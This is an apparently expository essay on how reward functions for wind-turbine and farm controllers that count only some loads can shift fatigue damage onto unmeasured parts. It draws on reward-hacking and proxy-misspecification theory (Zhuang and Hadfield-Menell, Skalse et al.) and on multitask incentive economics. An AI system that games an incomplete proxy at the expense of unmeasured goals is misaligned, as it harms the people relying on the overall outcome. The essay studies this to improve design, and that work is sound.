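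A reward that covers only certain frequencies can miss load added at others. *Fault-Tolerant Individual Pitch Control of Floating Offshore Wind Turbines* compares two versions of a controller that has to send small test movements to the blades to keep learning how the turbine responds. One version added a random signal of up to 0.25 degrees to the blade angles, which spread its movements over all frequencies. The other used only movements that repeat once or twice per rotor turn. Both reduced blade bending at those two frequencies by similar amounts, but the random signal increased blade bending and pitch activity at other frequencies, which could raise the failure rate, according to the paper. The extra vibration came from the test signal rather than the waterbed effect, but a reward that covered only the once- and twice-per-turn loads would still have rated the two versions about equally.

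The trade-off is more severe for machines that first respond in the wrong direction, which means that L has a zero in the right half of the complex plane. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a weighted version of the integral for this case. High frequencies have very little weight in it, so moving the amplification there no longer helps. Suryanarayanan and Dixit, in *On the Dynamics of the Pitch Control Loop*, found that the distribution of mass and stiffness in the blades can produce such a zero between blade pitch and the fore-aft movement of the tower top at certain operating conditions. The design of the blades can therefore limit how much a controller can reduce this movement by pitching them all together.

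Emami-Naeini and de Roover also prove a version for loops with several signals, where |det S| replaces |S|. This determinant is the product of the amplification factors in independent directions of motion, so feedback could halve one kind of motion and double another at the same frequency without any change at other frequencies.

The theorem applies only loosely to a trained turbine controller. A neural network is not linear, and a turbine's response changes with the wind speed, so the integral is at best an approximation for small movements around a steady state. The theorem also covers only feedback, so it does not limit a controller that acts on advance information, such as Loew and Bottasso's lidar readings, in the same way. The integral does not give the amount of pitch-drive wear that accompanies a given reduction in blade load.

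### Two parts and one load

A small example shows how much harm a shift can do. Two identical parts, A and B, share a load cycle of size 1. A carries x and B carries 1 − x, and each suffers damage equal to its load to the power m. The total damage is

xᵐ + (1 − x)ᵐ

An equal split gives the lowest possible total damage, 2 · (1/2)ᵐ. If the reward covers only A, the score is highest when A carries nothing, so B carries the full load and the total damage is 1. This is 2^(m−1) times the damage under an equal split, or 8 times at m = 4 and 512 times at m = 10.

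Total damage is the right measure if a mechanic can replace each part as it wears out. If the first failure ends the machine's life, only the more damaged part matters. B fails 2ᵐ times sooner than either part would under an equal split, or 16 times sooner at m = 4 and 1,024 times sooner at m = 10. The table gives both measures, with the equal split set to 1.

| Load on A and B | Total damage, m = 4 | Total damage, m = 10 | Life to first failure, m = 4 | Life to first failure, m = 10 |
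|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.24 | 3.15 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 2.56 | 28.8 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| 0 and 1 | 8 | 512 | 0.063 | 0.001 |

Moving a fifth of A's load to B, as in the second row, cuts the machine's life by more than half for steel and by about 84% for glass fibre.

The shift may be harmless if B is stronger. Suppose B can carry s times as much load as A for the same damage, so that its damage is (load/s)ᵐ. Putting everything on B then does the same total damage as an equal split when

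sᵐ = 2ᵐ − 1

This gives s ≈ 1.97 at m = 4 and just below 2 at m = 10. Above that strength, the shift causes less total damage than an equal split.

Even then, shifting all the load onto B goes too far. With s = 1.97 and m = 4, the best split puts about 29% of the load on A and 71% on B, and loading B alone does 2.8 times as much damage as the best split. Under a power law, a lightly loaded part suffers almost no damage, so taking the last bit of load off A prevents very little damage, while adding it to the heavily loaded B causes much more.

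If the first failure ends the machine's life, B must be at least twice as strong as A for the full shift to be harmless, whatever the value of m. With s = 2 and m = 4, A fails first under an equal split. Moving load onto B lengthens the machine's life until B carries two-thirds of the load, when both parts wear equally fast and the machine lasts about five times as long. Moving the rest onto B shortens the machine's life back to its starting value, although the score for A rises throughout the shift.

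B may also be cheaper to replace than A. If the two are equally strong, shifting the whole load to B saves money on replacements only when A costs more than 15 times as much as B at m = 4, or more than 1,023 times as much at m = 10. Collet and colleagues assumed a price ratio of 1,000 to 1 between blade bending and blade angle, which would justify much more work for the pitch drives.

Few machines conserve load as strictly as this example does. Suppose that for each unit of load taken off A, only a fraction k turns up on B. If the two parts are identical and start with equal loads, relieving A completely lowers the total damage as long as

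(1 + k)ᵐ < 2

The relief does net harm when k, the share of the load that reappears on the other part, exceeds 0.19 at m = 4 or 0.07 at m = 10. In glass fibre, where m = 10, a tenth of the load is therefore enough to do net harm. If the first failure ends the machine's life, any positive k shortens that life.

### Trade-offs without a limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete proxy must eventually make things worse. They describe the world as a list of attributes, each of which increases utility. In a machine, each attribute could be one part's relief from load. Under a resource constraint, an agent that has used up the resource can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those, and the agent keeps increasing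 the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a measured attribute, and score higher. This happens in the two-part example, where B ends up under the highest load it can receive.

That result alone does not make the outcome bad, because the floor might be quite comfortable. Their main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The theorem holds for any incomplete proxy and any level u, however low. Utility eventually drops below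 u, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider all feasible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest proxy score.
2. Starting from that state, lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise a measured one.
3. The proxy score is now higher than in any state with utility of at least u, so utility in the new state must be below u.
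4. An agent that pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value must therefore end up in states with utility below u.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the proxy's score rises as far as it can while utility repeatedly returns to u or above.

Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are together enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and require this sensitivity to fall towards zero as the attribute grows. Relief from fatigue also has diminishing returns, since each further reduction in a part's load prevents less damage than the one before.

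Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains. The loss is limited, though. If the proxy is the sum of the two measured attributes, it is highest when each is about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, compared with a possible 20.

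Machines resemble this limited case more than the unlimited one. In the two-part example, A's load can't fall below zero, so the shift stops once B carries the whole load. Torque limits, speed limits and mechanical stops also cap the load that a controller can impose. Such limits rule out unbounded loss, but they protect the machine only if the omitted part can survive at the limit. With m = 10, an ordinary limit can allow a 512-fold increase in damage.

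The resource constraint is also a strong assumption, because it implies a trade-off between every pair of attributes. Some parts of a turbine hardly affect one another, as the nearly unchanged shaft loads in Coquelet and colleagues' tests suggest. A poorly tuned controller may also waste effort, in which case a better one can reduce several loads at once. The theorems describe what happens after the agent has eliminated that waste.

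Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a proxy can be safe for a while. Small improvements in the proxy also improve utility if it contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state and the agent is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as a measured one gains from it. In the two-part example, the more heavily loaded part has the higher sensitivity. Suppose A starts with a load of 0.7 and B with 0.3. Rewarding relief for A alone then reduces the total damage until the loads are equal, by roughly half at m = 4 and by 93% at m = 10. Shifting more load to B after that increases the damage, and once A's load is below 0.3 the machine is worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, among other remedies, changing the proxy as the sensitivities change.

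### When the best incentive is none

Economists studied the same problem in pay design. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of factory workers who must both produce goods and look after their machines. Output is easier to count than care of the machines, so workers on piece rates may neglect or abuse them.

In their model a worker divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The employer sees t₁ with some random error and pays a fixed wage plus α₁ for each unit of measured performance. The best rate of pay is

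α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

The numerator comes from the worker's response to a higher rate. The worker does more of the measured task until the extra burden matches the extra pay. If the tasks compete (C₁₂ > 0), each additional unit of t₁ reduces t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, so the employer gains B₁ and loses B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂. The denominator lowers the rate further, because pay that depends on a noisy measurement exposes the worker to risk that the employer has to compensate.

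The best rate of pay for output is zero when the gain from extra production equals the loss from displaced care. Suppose an hour of machine care is worth twice as much as an hour of production, and each extra hour of production displaces half an hour of care. The numerator is then 1 − 2 · ½ = 0, and the employer should pay nothing for output even if the count is perfectly accurate. If each extra hour displaces more than half an hour of care, the best rate is negative.

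The best incentive rate for the measured task is also zero when an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. Any positive rate, however small, then draws all the worker's effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodelling. A bonus for finishing on time would take the builder's attention away from qualities nobody can measure, such as care over details. If the job is worthless without those qualities, a fixed price with no bonus is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The argument assumes that people will do some work without any incentive and divide it as the employer asks.

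Strong rewards for output are less likely to lead to neglect of a machine when the worker is an independent contractor who owns it, because the contractor bears the loss when it wears out. An employee does not bear that loss, so in the model an employer who needs both production and care pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as consistent with this. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no pay linked to sales or profit.

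A controller differs from a worker in having no private burden of effort, and standard training takes no account of risk. The denominator is then 1. What remains is

α₁ = B₁ − k · B₂

where k now stands for a physical exchange rate, the extra load on the omitted part for each unit of relief to the measured part. With k = 1, the two-part example gives m · x^(m−1) − m · (1 − x)^(m−1). This is positive while A carries more load than B, zero when they carry the same, and negative after that. No constant weight on A's relief is right throughout.

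The advice to weaken the incentive does not apply directly to training a controller. If blade relief is the only term in the reward, halving its weight changes nothing, because the same policy still has the highest score. The weight matters only relative to other terms, such as energy output or a penalty on movement. A worker on a fixed wage still does some useful work, but if the only term has a weight of zero, the training algorithm has nothing to learn from. The turbine equivalent of a fixed wage would be to keep the conventional controller and not train on blade relief.

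Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits a machine best when neglect later lowers the value of the equipment. A trained controller that saves energy this month by wearing out a gearbox over ten years is much like an employee on piece rates.

### Why almost no omission is completely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that a designer can almost never find a simpler reward that never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. The paper calls two rewards *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

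Their introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of equal value to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the two rooms the proxy counts, so leaving it out can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse one.

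This example works because the robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. The main theorem covers sets of policies that allow small adjustments in every direction, such as slight changes in how often the controller takes each action. On any such set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. A useful proxy is therefore hackable if its ranking differs at all from that of the true reward.

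The proof relies on a policy's expected total reward being a weighted sum. Each policy has a visit count for every state and action, which is the number of times it is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Its expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Two rewards are therefore like two flat ramps over the same ground, where each point on the ground is a policy. Some step always leads up one ramp and down the other, unless one ramp is level or both slope in the same direction, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

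The theorem applies even if we consider only policies that score within a small margin of the best, because those policies still allow small adjustments in every direction.

Limits on the actuators do not make the reward unhackable either. A cap on how fast the blades can turn rules out some policies and may reduce the worst possible damage, but it still allows small changes among the remaining policies. A reward based on blade damage is unhackable only if counting damage to the omitted parts would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In Kwon and Zhu's tests, two omitted ageing factors fell along with the measured cost, but this does not show that they would do so under every policy.

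The theorem does not establish how large the harm is or how likely training is to cause it. The two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order may differ only trivially in damage, or training may never come near them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also counts some harmless cases as hackable, such as when the proxy gives a low score to an elaborate policy that would be excellent for the whole machine but that training is unlikely to find.

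The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the present state and action, so for fatigue damage the state must include the unmatched turning points. The theorem does not cover a machine's life up to its first failure, because that depends on the most damaged part and is not a sum of rewards over time. The two-part example shows that the problem still occurs in this case, since moving from an equal split to 0.4 and 0.6 raises A's score and shortens the machine's life.

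Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of policies, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. The only exception is a list whose policies all have the same visit counts. This result applies to an operator choosing among, say, five fixed controllers for a turbine. The operator could estimate each controller's damage to every important part and check whether the blade score ever ranks two controllers in the wrong order. There is no such short list to check when a learning algorithm can adjust thousands of network weights by tiny amounts.

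## What happens to the rest of a wind turbine when a controller spares its blades?

Individual pitch control (IPC) typically lowers fatigue loads at the blade roots by about a fifth in simulation, but the pitch drives and the bearings they turn move much more, and the turbine may lose a little power. The effect on the tower depends on which of the blades' vibrations the controller cancels. The most detailed figures come from studies of hand-designed controllers. Studies of learned controllers cover fewer parts, so they are more likely to miss load that shifts from one part to another.

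### How individual pitch control works

Each blade's load rises and falls once per turn, and the three blades are always at different points in this cycle. Conventional IPC converts the three oscillating loads into two numbers that stay constant in a steady wind. Hummel, Kober and Mulders (2025), in *Output-constrained individual pitch control methods using the multiblade coordinate transformation*, describe the method. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the bending moments at the blade roots, and ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃ are the blades' positions around the rotor, measured from straight up, then

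M_tilt = (2/3) · Σ M_b cos ψ_b

M_yaw = (2/3) · Σ M_b sin ψ_b

The tilt moment tips the rotor backwards or forwards, and the yaw moment twists it to the left or right. Suppose the load on each blade is 10 + 2 cos ψ, where ψ is the blade's angle from the top of the turn, so the load peaks there. The cosines for the three blades sum to zero, so the constant 10 drops out, and their squares sum to 3/2. The tilt moment is then (2/3) · 2 · (3/2) = 2 at every instant, and the yaw moment is zero.

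The controller keeps adjusting two pitch angles, θ_tilt and θ_yaw, until both moments disappear. It then converts the angles back into a movement for each blade:

blade angle = common angle + θ_tilt cos ψ_b + θ_yaw sin ψ_b

Each blade therefore swings once per turn, a third of a turn behind the blade ahead of it. The blades and drives take time to respond, so a correction meant for the tilt moment partly affects the yaw moment instead. Designers compensate by shifting the timing of the swing. Hummel and colleagues calculated a shift of 24.5 degrees for their turbine.

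The tower benefits less directly than the blades. When the loads on three identical blades combine at the hub, a once-per-turn load on the blades becomes a steady load on the tower, which causes no fatigue. Loads that repeat two or four times per turn become a vibration at three times per turn, which does cause fatigue. A controller that cancels only the once-per-turn load leaves this vibration. Cancelling the twice-per-turn load as well would help the tower, but the blades would have to add a second, faster swing to the first. Hummel and colleagues cancelled only the once-per-turn load. Their simulated tower was free to move, but they report only the loads on the blades.

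Individual pitch control (IPC) also changes how hard the wind drives the rotor. Coquelet and colleagues found that IPC reduced power by a few percent at 10 m/s but had no significant effect at 15 m/s. Each blade loses some driving force at the top of its turn and does not recover all of it at the bottom. In strong wind, the ordinary controller compensates by turning all the blades slightly. At 10 m/s the blades are already at their most productive angle, so turning them cannot recover the lost power. The learned controller lost about 1% more power than conventional IPC did, and its reward had no term for power.

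### How much pitching the blades' relief costs

Hummel and colleagues measured the trade-off between blade load and pitch movement on the IEA 15-megawatt turbine, a published design that researchers use for simulations. Their actuator duty cycle (ADC) is

ADC = (1/T) · ∫ |pitch rate| / (maximum pitch rate) dt

over a period T. This is the average speed of the pitch drives as a fraction of their top speed, which is 2 degrees per second on this turbine. An ADC of 0.1 means that the blades turn at 0.2 degrees per second on average.

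Conventional individual pitch control (IPC), which the paper calls full IPC, tries to remove the whole once-per-turn load. The paper's version removes only the part above a chosen limit. It was tested with two forms of the limit, one applied to the tilt and yaw moments separately and the other to their combined size, √(M_tilt² + M_yaw²).

An ordinary controller that aims for a fixed load would also raise a smaller load up to that level. The measured load cannot prevent this, because it already includes the effect of the pitching. The new controllers therefore estimate the load that the blades would carry without IPC:

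M_without = M_measured − (∂M/∂θ) · θ

Here θ is the current tilt or yaw pitch angle, and ∂M/∂θ is the change in moment per degree of θ. The controllers use the estimate to make sure they only push the load towards zero.

Hummel and colleagues ran every setting in ten turbulent winds averaging 15 m/s and collected 30 minutes of data from each. The two forms of the limit performed almost equally well. The table shows the two intermediate settings for which Hummel and colleagues give figures, and the ADC values at the ends follow from those figures. The last column is illustrative and assumes that full IPC lowers the blade's DEL by 20% and that the blade is glass fibre (m = 10).

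| Setting | ADC | Share of the added ADC | Share of the DEL reduction | Damage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No IPC | about 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Loose limit | 0.055 | 16.4% | 50% | 35% |
| Tighter limit | 0.094 | 50% | 87% | 15% |
| Full IPC | about 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 11% |

The loose limit achieves half of the load reduction that full IPC achieves, so if full IPC lowers the DEL by 20%, the loose limit lowers it by 10%. The abstract gives this result as a 50% load reduction for 16.4% of the actuator effort, which is easy to misread as halving the blade load. The 16.4% is a share of the pitching that full IPC adds. The drives already move to control the rotor speed, so their total ADC under the loose limit is about 36% of its value under full IPC.

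The last part of the load reduction requires by far the most movement from the pitch drives per unit of DEL, about 12 times as much as the first half. Going from the tighter limit to full IPC uses half of the added pitching to gain the final 13% of the DEL reduction. In the illustration, this step prevents only another 4% of the original damage.

The curve bends this way because large load peaks dominate the DEL. With a loose limit, the blades move only to cut those peaks, while full IPC also moves them to reduce small loads that add little to fatigue. Weakening a conventional controller's response does not have the same benefit, because it reduces large and small loads alike and its corrections lag behind the wind. The trade-off is then closer to a straight line.

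A stronger response can harm both parts at once. Conventional IPC gave the lowest blade load at a moderate strength, with a response frequency of 0.75 radians per second. Above that, the controller came closer to instability and added oscillations, so the blade DEL and the pitch activity both rose. The average tilt and yaw error kept shrinking, so a designer who measured only that error would have missed the problem.

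These figures apply to one turbine at one average wind speed. The simulations also left out the dynamics of the pitch drives, and in a few runs the controllers commanded pitch rates above the maximum. Even so, a reward that counts only blade load would favour full IPC over the tighter limit for a small further reduction in that load, however much pitching it took.

### Is duty cycle a good measure of bearing wear?

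The duty cycle measures how far or how long the blades pitch, but a blade bearing's life also depends on the size of each movement. Stammler, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Effect of load reduction mechanisms on loads and blade bearing movements*, using the IWT7.5-164, a 7.5-megawatt research design with a rotor 164 metres across. They ran 216 ten-minute simulations at wind speeds from 3 to 25 m/s, with and without individual pitch control (IPC), and scaled the results to a 20-year life.

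IPC did what it should for the blades. The DEL for bending out of the rotor plane fell by 20% with a fatigue exponent of m = 4 and by 19% with m = 10. Bending within the rotor plane, which this controller does not target, fell by less than 1%. The blade bearings moved further in total but made 26% fewer swings:

| Size of swing, trough to peak | Without IPC | With IPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.55 degrees | 62.0 million | 22.0 million |
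| 0.55 to 1.55 degrees | 10.3 million | 6.1 million |
| Over 1.55 degrees | 2.9 million | 27.9 million |

Small swings disappeared because of the way this turbine controls its generator. Without individual pitch control (IPC), the turbine's controller keeps making tiny adjustments to all three blades to hold the generator torque steady. IPC lowers the torque slightly, which makes many of these adjustments unnecessary. On a turbine with a different controller, IPC might add large swings without removing the small ones.

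Small swings can damage the bearing because its balls don't roll far enough to draw in lubricant. Laboratory tests suggest that a lubricant film forms only if a ball travels at least 1.5 times the width of its contact with the track. In this bearing the contact is 2.1 to 2.9 millimetres wide and half a degree of pitch moves a ball about 10 millimetres, so the threshold is a swing of about a fifth of a degree. Below it, metal rubs on metal and leaves marks called false brinelling. Engineers had described this damage by 1937, after finding it in the wheel bearings of new cars that had shaken during delivery. If the swings keep pushing lubricant out, the contact can run dry and wear much faster, which is called fretting corrosion.

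Large swings cause a different kind of damage, called rolling contact fatigue. Balls that roll back and forth under load gradually open cracks beneath the surface of the track, until pieces flake off. Stammler and colleagues conclude that IPC clearly raises the risk of this damage. They estimate that each ball rolls 6,228 kilometres over the turbine's life with IPC, about 16 times the 381 kilometres it rolls without it. Their own counts of swings imply a smaller increase, with total movement roughly tripling if each group of swings has the average size for its range.

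IPC therefore appears to reduce the risk of surface wear in a blade bearing but increase the risk of fatigue in the same bearing. This could be worthwhile, since Stammler and colleagues regard wear, where it occurs, as what ends a blade bearing's life. They do not reach a final conclusion, because the large number of swings is still a risk and nobody has a well-validated way to calculate the life of a bearing that swings back and forth. Their conclusion about wear also comes from laboratory tests at much lower contact pressures than a blade bearing experiences.

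The duty cycle shows almost none of this. Stammler and colleagues measure it as the time the drives spend moving, which rose by only 4.6%. Other studies found larger increases, and Stammler and colleagues attribute the difference to their IPC working only once the common blade angle exceeds 2.3 degrees. Hummel and colleagues measure it as distance, which rose about fourfold between no IPC and full IPC on a different turbine. The two figures are not comparable, and neither measure separates harmful movements from harmless ones. One swing of 4 degrees adds as much to the distance as forty swings of 0.1 degrees, but only the small swings are short enough to keep lubricant out.

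This matters for the obvious remedy of adding a penalty on pitch activity to the reward. A controller could lower a penalty on total movement by replacing large swings with small ones. In a steady wind, Hummel and colleagues' controller held the load at its limit of 1 meganewton-metre by swinging each blade through just under 0.4 degrees from trough to peak. On Stammler and colleagues' turbine, a swing of that size would fall in the smallest group but would still be large enough for a lubricant film. Smaller corrections would not be. A lower duty cycle could therefore come with more surface wear, though neither study tested this.

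The duty cycle may be a better guide to wear in the motors and gears that turn the blades. Those parts are also easier to replace, since a new bearing means taking off a blade. A designer who wants to protect the whole pitch system would need at least two measures for the bearing, one for distance rolled under load and one for small swings.

### What the first learned controllers left out

Coquelet and colleagues' neural network, which they published in 2022, is an early example of a controller that learned IPC by trial and error. Its reward covered only the imbalance in out-of-plane blade bending. They also checked several loads that the reward left out:

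- **Tilting and yawing moments on the rotor shaft.** Conventional IPC lowered these DELs slightly and the learned controller did not, so leaving them out of the reward cost the turbine a small benefit.
- **Blade bending at higher frequencies.** Above about one and a half times the rotor's turning frequency, the blade loads were almost the same with IPC as without it. In this test, at least, the controller did not reduce the once-per-turn load by noticeably amplifying faster vibrations in the blades.
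- **Pitch movement.** The blades swung about as far as they did under conventional IPC, but with lower speeds and accelerations.

The extra pitching is the only sign that load moved onto an unmeasured component. Coquelet and colleagues did not report a duty cycle, and Stammler and colleagues' results show why more movement does not necessarily mean more wear. The Coquelet study therefore shows that a learned controller can shift work onto the drives, but not that the drives wear out sooner.

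The network learned in wind without turbulence and was then tested in more realistic, detailed airflow simulations. It matched conventional individual pitch control in light and moderate turbulence but reduced the blade load less when the turbulence intensity reached 14%. The study did not calculate tower loads, so any change in them would have gone unnoticed.

Another early comparison shows what happens when a load penalty is badly scaled. Schena, Gillyns and colleagues (2022), in *Control of a wind-turbine via machine learning techniques*, trained two controllers for a simulated 5-megawatt turbine. One was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The other was a simple linear rule with four adjustable numbers, which an optimiser chose by testing different values. Both set the generator torque and turned all the blades together, so neither performed IPC. Their reward was

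r = P / P_rated − (|F_x| + |F_y| + |F_z|)

where P is power and the three F terms are the wind forces on the rotor. Schena and colleagues divided each force by its average under an ordinary controller.

| Controller | Power | Force along the rotor axis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.05 MW | 295 kN |
| Linear rule | 2.80 MW | 82 kN |
| Neural network | 2.78 MW | 142 kN |

Both learned controllers reduced power by about 31%, which Schena and colleagues attribute to the weights in the reward. As scaled, each of the three force terms is about 1 or more under the ordinary controller, while the power term can't be much above 1 even at full output. Reducing force could therefore improve the reward more than producing electricity could.

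The scaling also gave the sideways and vertical forces far too much weight. The results list these forces as a few hundredths of a newton, compared with 295,000 newtons along the rotor axis. If the units are right, the reward gave doubling a negligible force the same weight as doubling the main thrust on the rotor. The neural network reduced the sideways force more than the linear rule did but reduced the main thrust less, whereas a controller with better priorities would have ignored the sideways force.

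The reward is a poor proxy for fatigue because it penalises steady force as much as varying force. Schena and colleagues plotted the average load along the blade, and under the learned controllers it no longer rose steadily towards the tip, so the load was distributed differently within the blade. They did not calculate DELs, so it is unknown whether any section of the blade lost fatigue life. The simulation had no moving tower and did not calculate drivetrain or pitch-drive loads, so the study cannot show whether load shifted onto those parts, only that such a reward would not penalise a controller for shifting it there.

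### Why steering a wake loads the next turbine

A turbine's wake, the slow and turbulent air behind it, reduces the power of any turbine in it. In *wake steering*, the controller turns the front turbine slightly away from the wind, which pushes its wake to one side. The front turbine loses some power, but the one behind can gain more than the front one loses.

However, the wake often still hits part of the next rotor. Each blade then passes through the slower air in the wake and the faster air outside it once per turn.

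Coquelet and colleagues simulated two turbines six rotor diameters apart in 12 m/s wind. When they turned the front turbine by 20 degrees, the rear one produced more power than it had when fully in the wake, but its blade DEL was also higher. IPC reduced the DEL, though by less than it did for the front turbine, probably because the airflow was complex.

The damage-equivalent load (DEL) on the front turbine's blades fell partly because of the direction in which the rotor was turned. Turning it to one side of the wind partly cancels the effect of the stronger wind at the top, while turning it to the other side increases that effect. If only the front turbine's blades are measured, steering in the favourable direction can therefore look like an improvement even as the load on the next turbine rises.

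Coquelet and colleagues chose the 20-degree angle themselves, so their test shows how load can move between turbines, but it doesn't show that a learned controller would move it. A controller that learned to maximise the farm's power could well choose such an angle, unless its reward also included the loads on downstream turbines.

The WFCRL benchmark penalizes the sum of the blade loads across the farm, so a reduction at one turbine can offset an increase at another. Suppose two turbines each have a blade load of 1, and steering changes the loads to 0.7 and 1.3. The sum is still 2, but if these are load ranges in glass fibre, the total damage is about seven times as high, with nearly all of it in the more heavily loaded blade.

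### Capping the load across a farm

Limiting the highest load avoids that particular exchange. Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained controllers for three simulated turbines standing in a row. Each turbine has its own learned controller, which can turn it up to 30 degrees away from the wind. All three receive the same reward:

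r = (farm power / baseline farm power − 1) − max(0, Δ − Δ_max)

Here Δ is the rise in the farm's highest blade DEL relative to its highest under ordinary controllers that face every turbine into the wind. The penalty applies only when this rise exceeds the cap, Δ_max. The reward can't fall below −10, which keeps extreme penalties from disrupting training. Åstrand and colleagues tested caps of 10%, 20% and 30%, and also trained controllers on power alone.

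Even a 10% cap would let damage build up 2.6 times as fast in a glass-fibre blade that stayed at the cap permanently. The figure would be 6.2 times with a 20% cap and 13.8 times with a 30% cap.

Comparing only the highest loads can also miss increases at less heavily loaded turbines. Suppose the blade DEL is normally 1 at the front turbine and 1.5 at the one behind. A 10% cap on the highest DEL would allow up to 1.65 at either turbine. The front turbine's load could then rise by 65% without a penalty, which would multiply the damage to a glass-fibre blade by about 150. A separate cap for each turbine would prevent this.

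Åstrand and colleagues tested one set of trained controllers for each cap in a single 3,000-second simulation, with turbulence that was not in the training data. Every set produced more power on average than the baseline.

| Training | Farm power | Blade loads |
|---|---|---|
| Power only | Highest | Rose on the middle turbine and fell on the front one |
| 30% cap | Slightly lower | Smaller rise downstream, with the controllers steering away from the cap |
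| 20% cap | Lowest of the four | Smaller rise downstream, with the controllers steering away from the cap |
| 10% cap | Higher than with the 20% cap | Fluctuated around the cap and at times exceeded it |

The controllers trained on power alone did demonstrate displacement, because training for power raised the blade DEL on the middle turbine, which their reward did not measure. This is the only clear rise in an unrewarded fatigue load among the three studies of learned controllers. The demonstration is limited because the controllers were not trained to protect any part, and the fall in the front turbine's load was a side effect. Coquelet and colleagues' explanation for such a fall does not apply here, because the simulated wind was equally strong at the top and bottom of the rotor.

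The controllers trained with the 10% cap exceeded it, so their higher power output is not a fair success. During training, the penalty also stayed active much longer with this cap than with the others, where it had largely disappeared after about 30,000 steps. Åstrand and colleagues suspect that these controllers operate so close to the limit that unfamiliar turbulence pushes them over it.

What the controllers observe may add to the problem. They receive the wind speed, the wind direction and their own turbine's angle, along with recent averages, but not the estimated loads, so they can learn which angles are usually safe but can't back off when the load happens to be high. The penalty may also be too weak. If Δ is a fraction, as it is in the formula for the cap, going one percentage point over the limit lowers the reward by exactly as much as a 1% gain in farm power raises it. A controller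 could then break the cap whenever the extra power raised the reward by more than the penalty lowered it.

The loads used in training are also approximate. A neural network trained on detailed simulations of a 2.3-megawatt turbine estimates each turbine's DEL from its angle and from the wind speed and turbulence in four sections of its rotor. The network uses ten-minute averages, so its estimates can leave out the effect of turning a turbine back and forth. Åstrand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the trained controllers with a rainflow count.

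The network estimates only out-of-plane bending at the blade root. It omits bending within the rotor plane, wear in the drives that turn the turbine, and loads on the tower, shaft and yaw bearing. The controllers can turn a turbine by up to 2.5 degrees every ten seconds, and the reward doesn't penalize this movement. A controller could keep every blade's load below its cap and still wear out the drives or overload a tower. Åstrand and colleagues recommend including several competing loads in future work. Bellini and colleagues' model for floating wind farms already covers the tower base and the yaw bearing, so a broader estimate looks feasible.

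## Does load also shift in hybrid vehicles, robots and human joints?

A controller that protects only the fuel cell in a hybrid vehicle has to shift load onto the battery, because together they must supply whatever power the driver asks for. How much this shortens battery life is less certain. In robots, a penalty on total effort allows wear to build up in a single joint. A 2026 simulation shows a related effect for human joints, in which a worker avoids one harmful task by taking up another.

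### Why the battery absorbs the swings

A fuel cell generates electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. Chen and Larsson (2026), in *Health-Aware Equivalent Consumption Minimization Strategy for Fuel Cell Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, explain that it responds slowly because gas takes time to move through it. Vehicles therefore pair it with a battery, which supplies peak power and stores energy from braking. Steady running also makes a fuel cell last longer. *Cost-minimization predictive energy management of a postal-delivery fuel cell electric vehicle* (2022) estimates its wear as a sum of four parts:

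D = d_change · T_change + d_low · T_low + d_high · T_high + d_start · N_start

The T terms are the hours spent under changing, low and high load, N_start is the number of times the cell turns on and off, and each d is a rate of wear.

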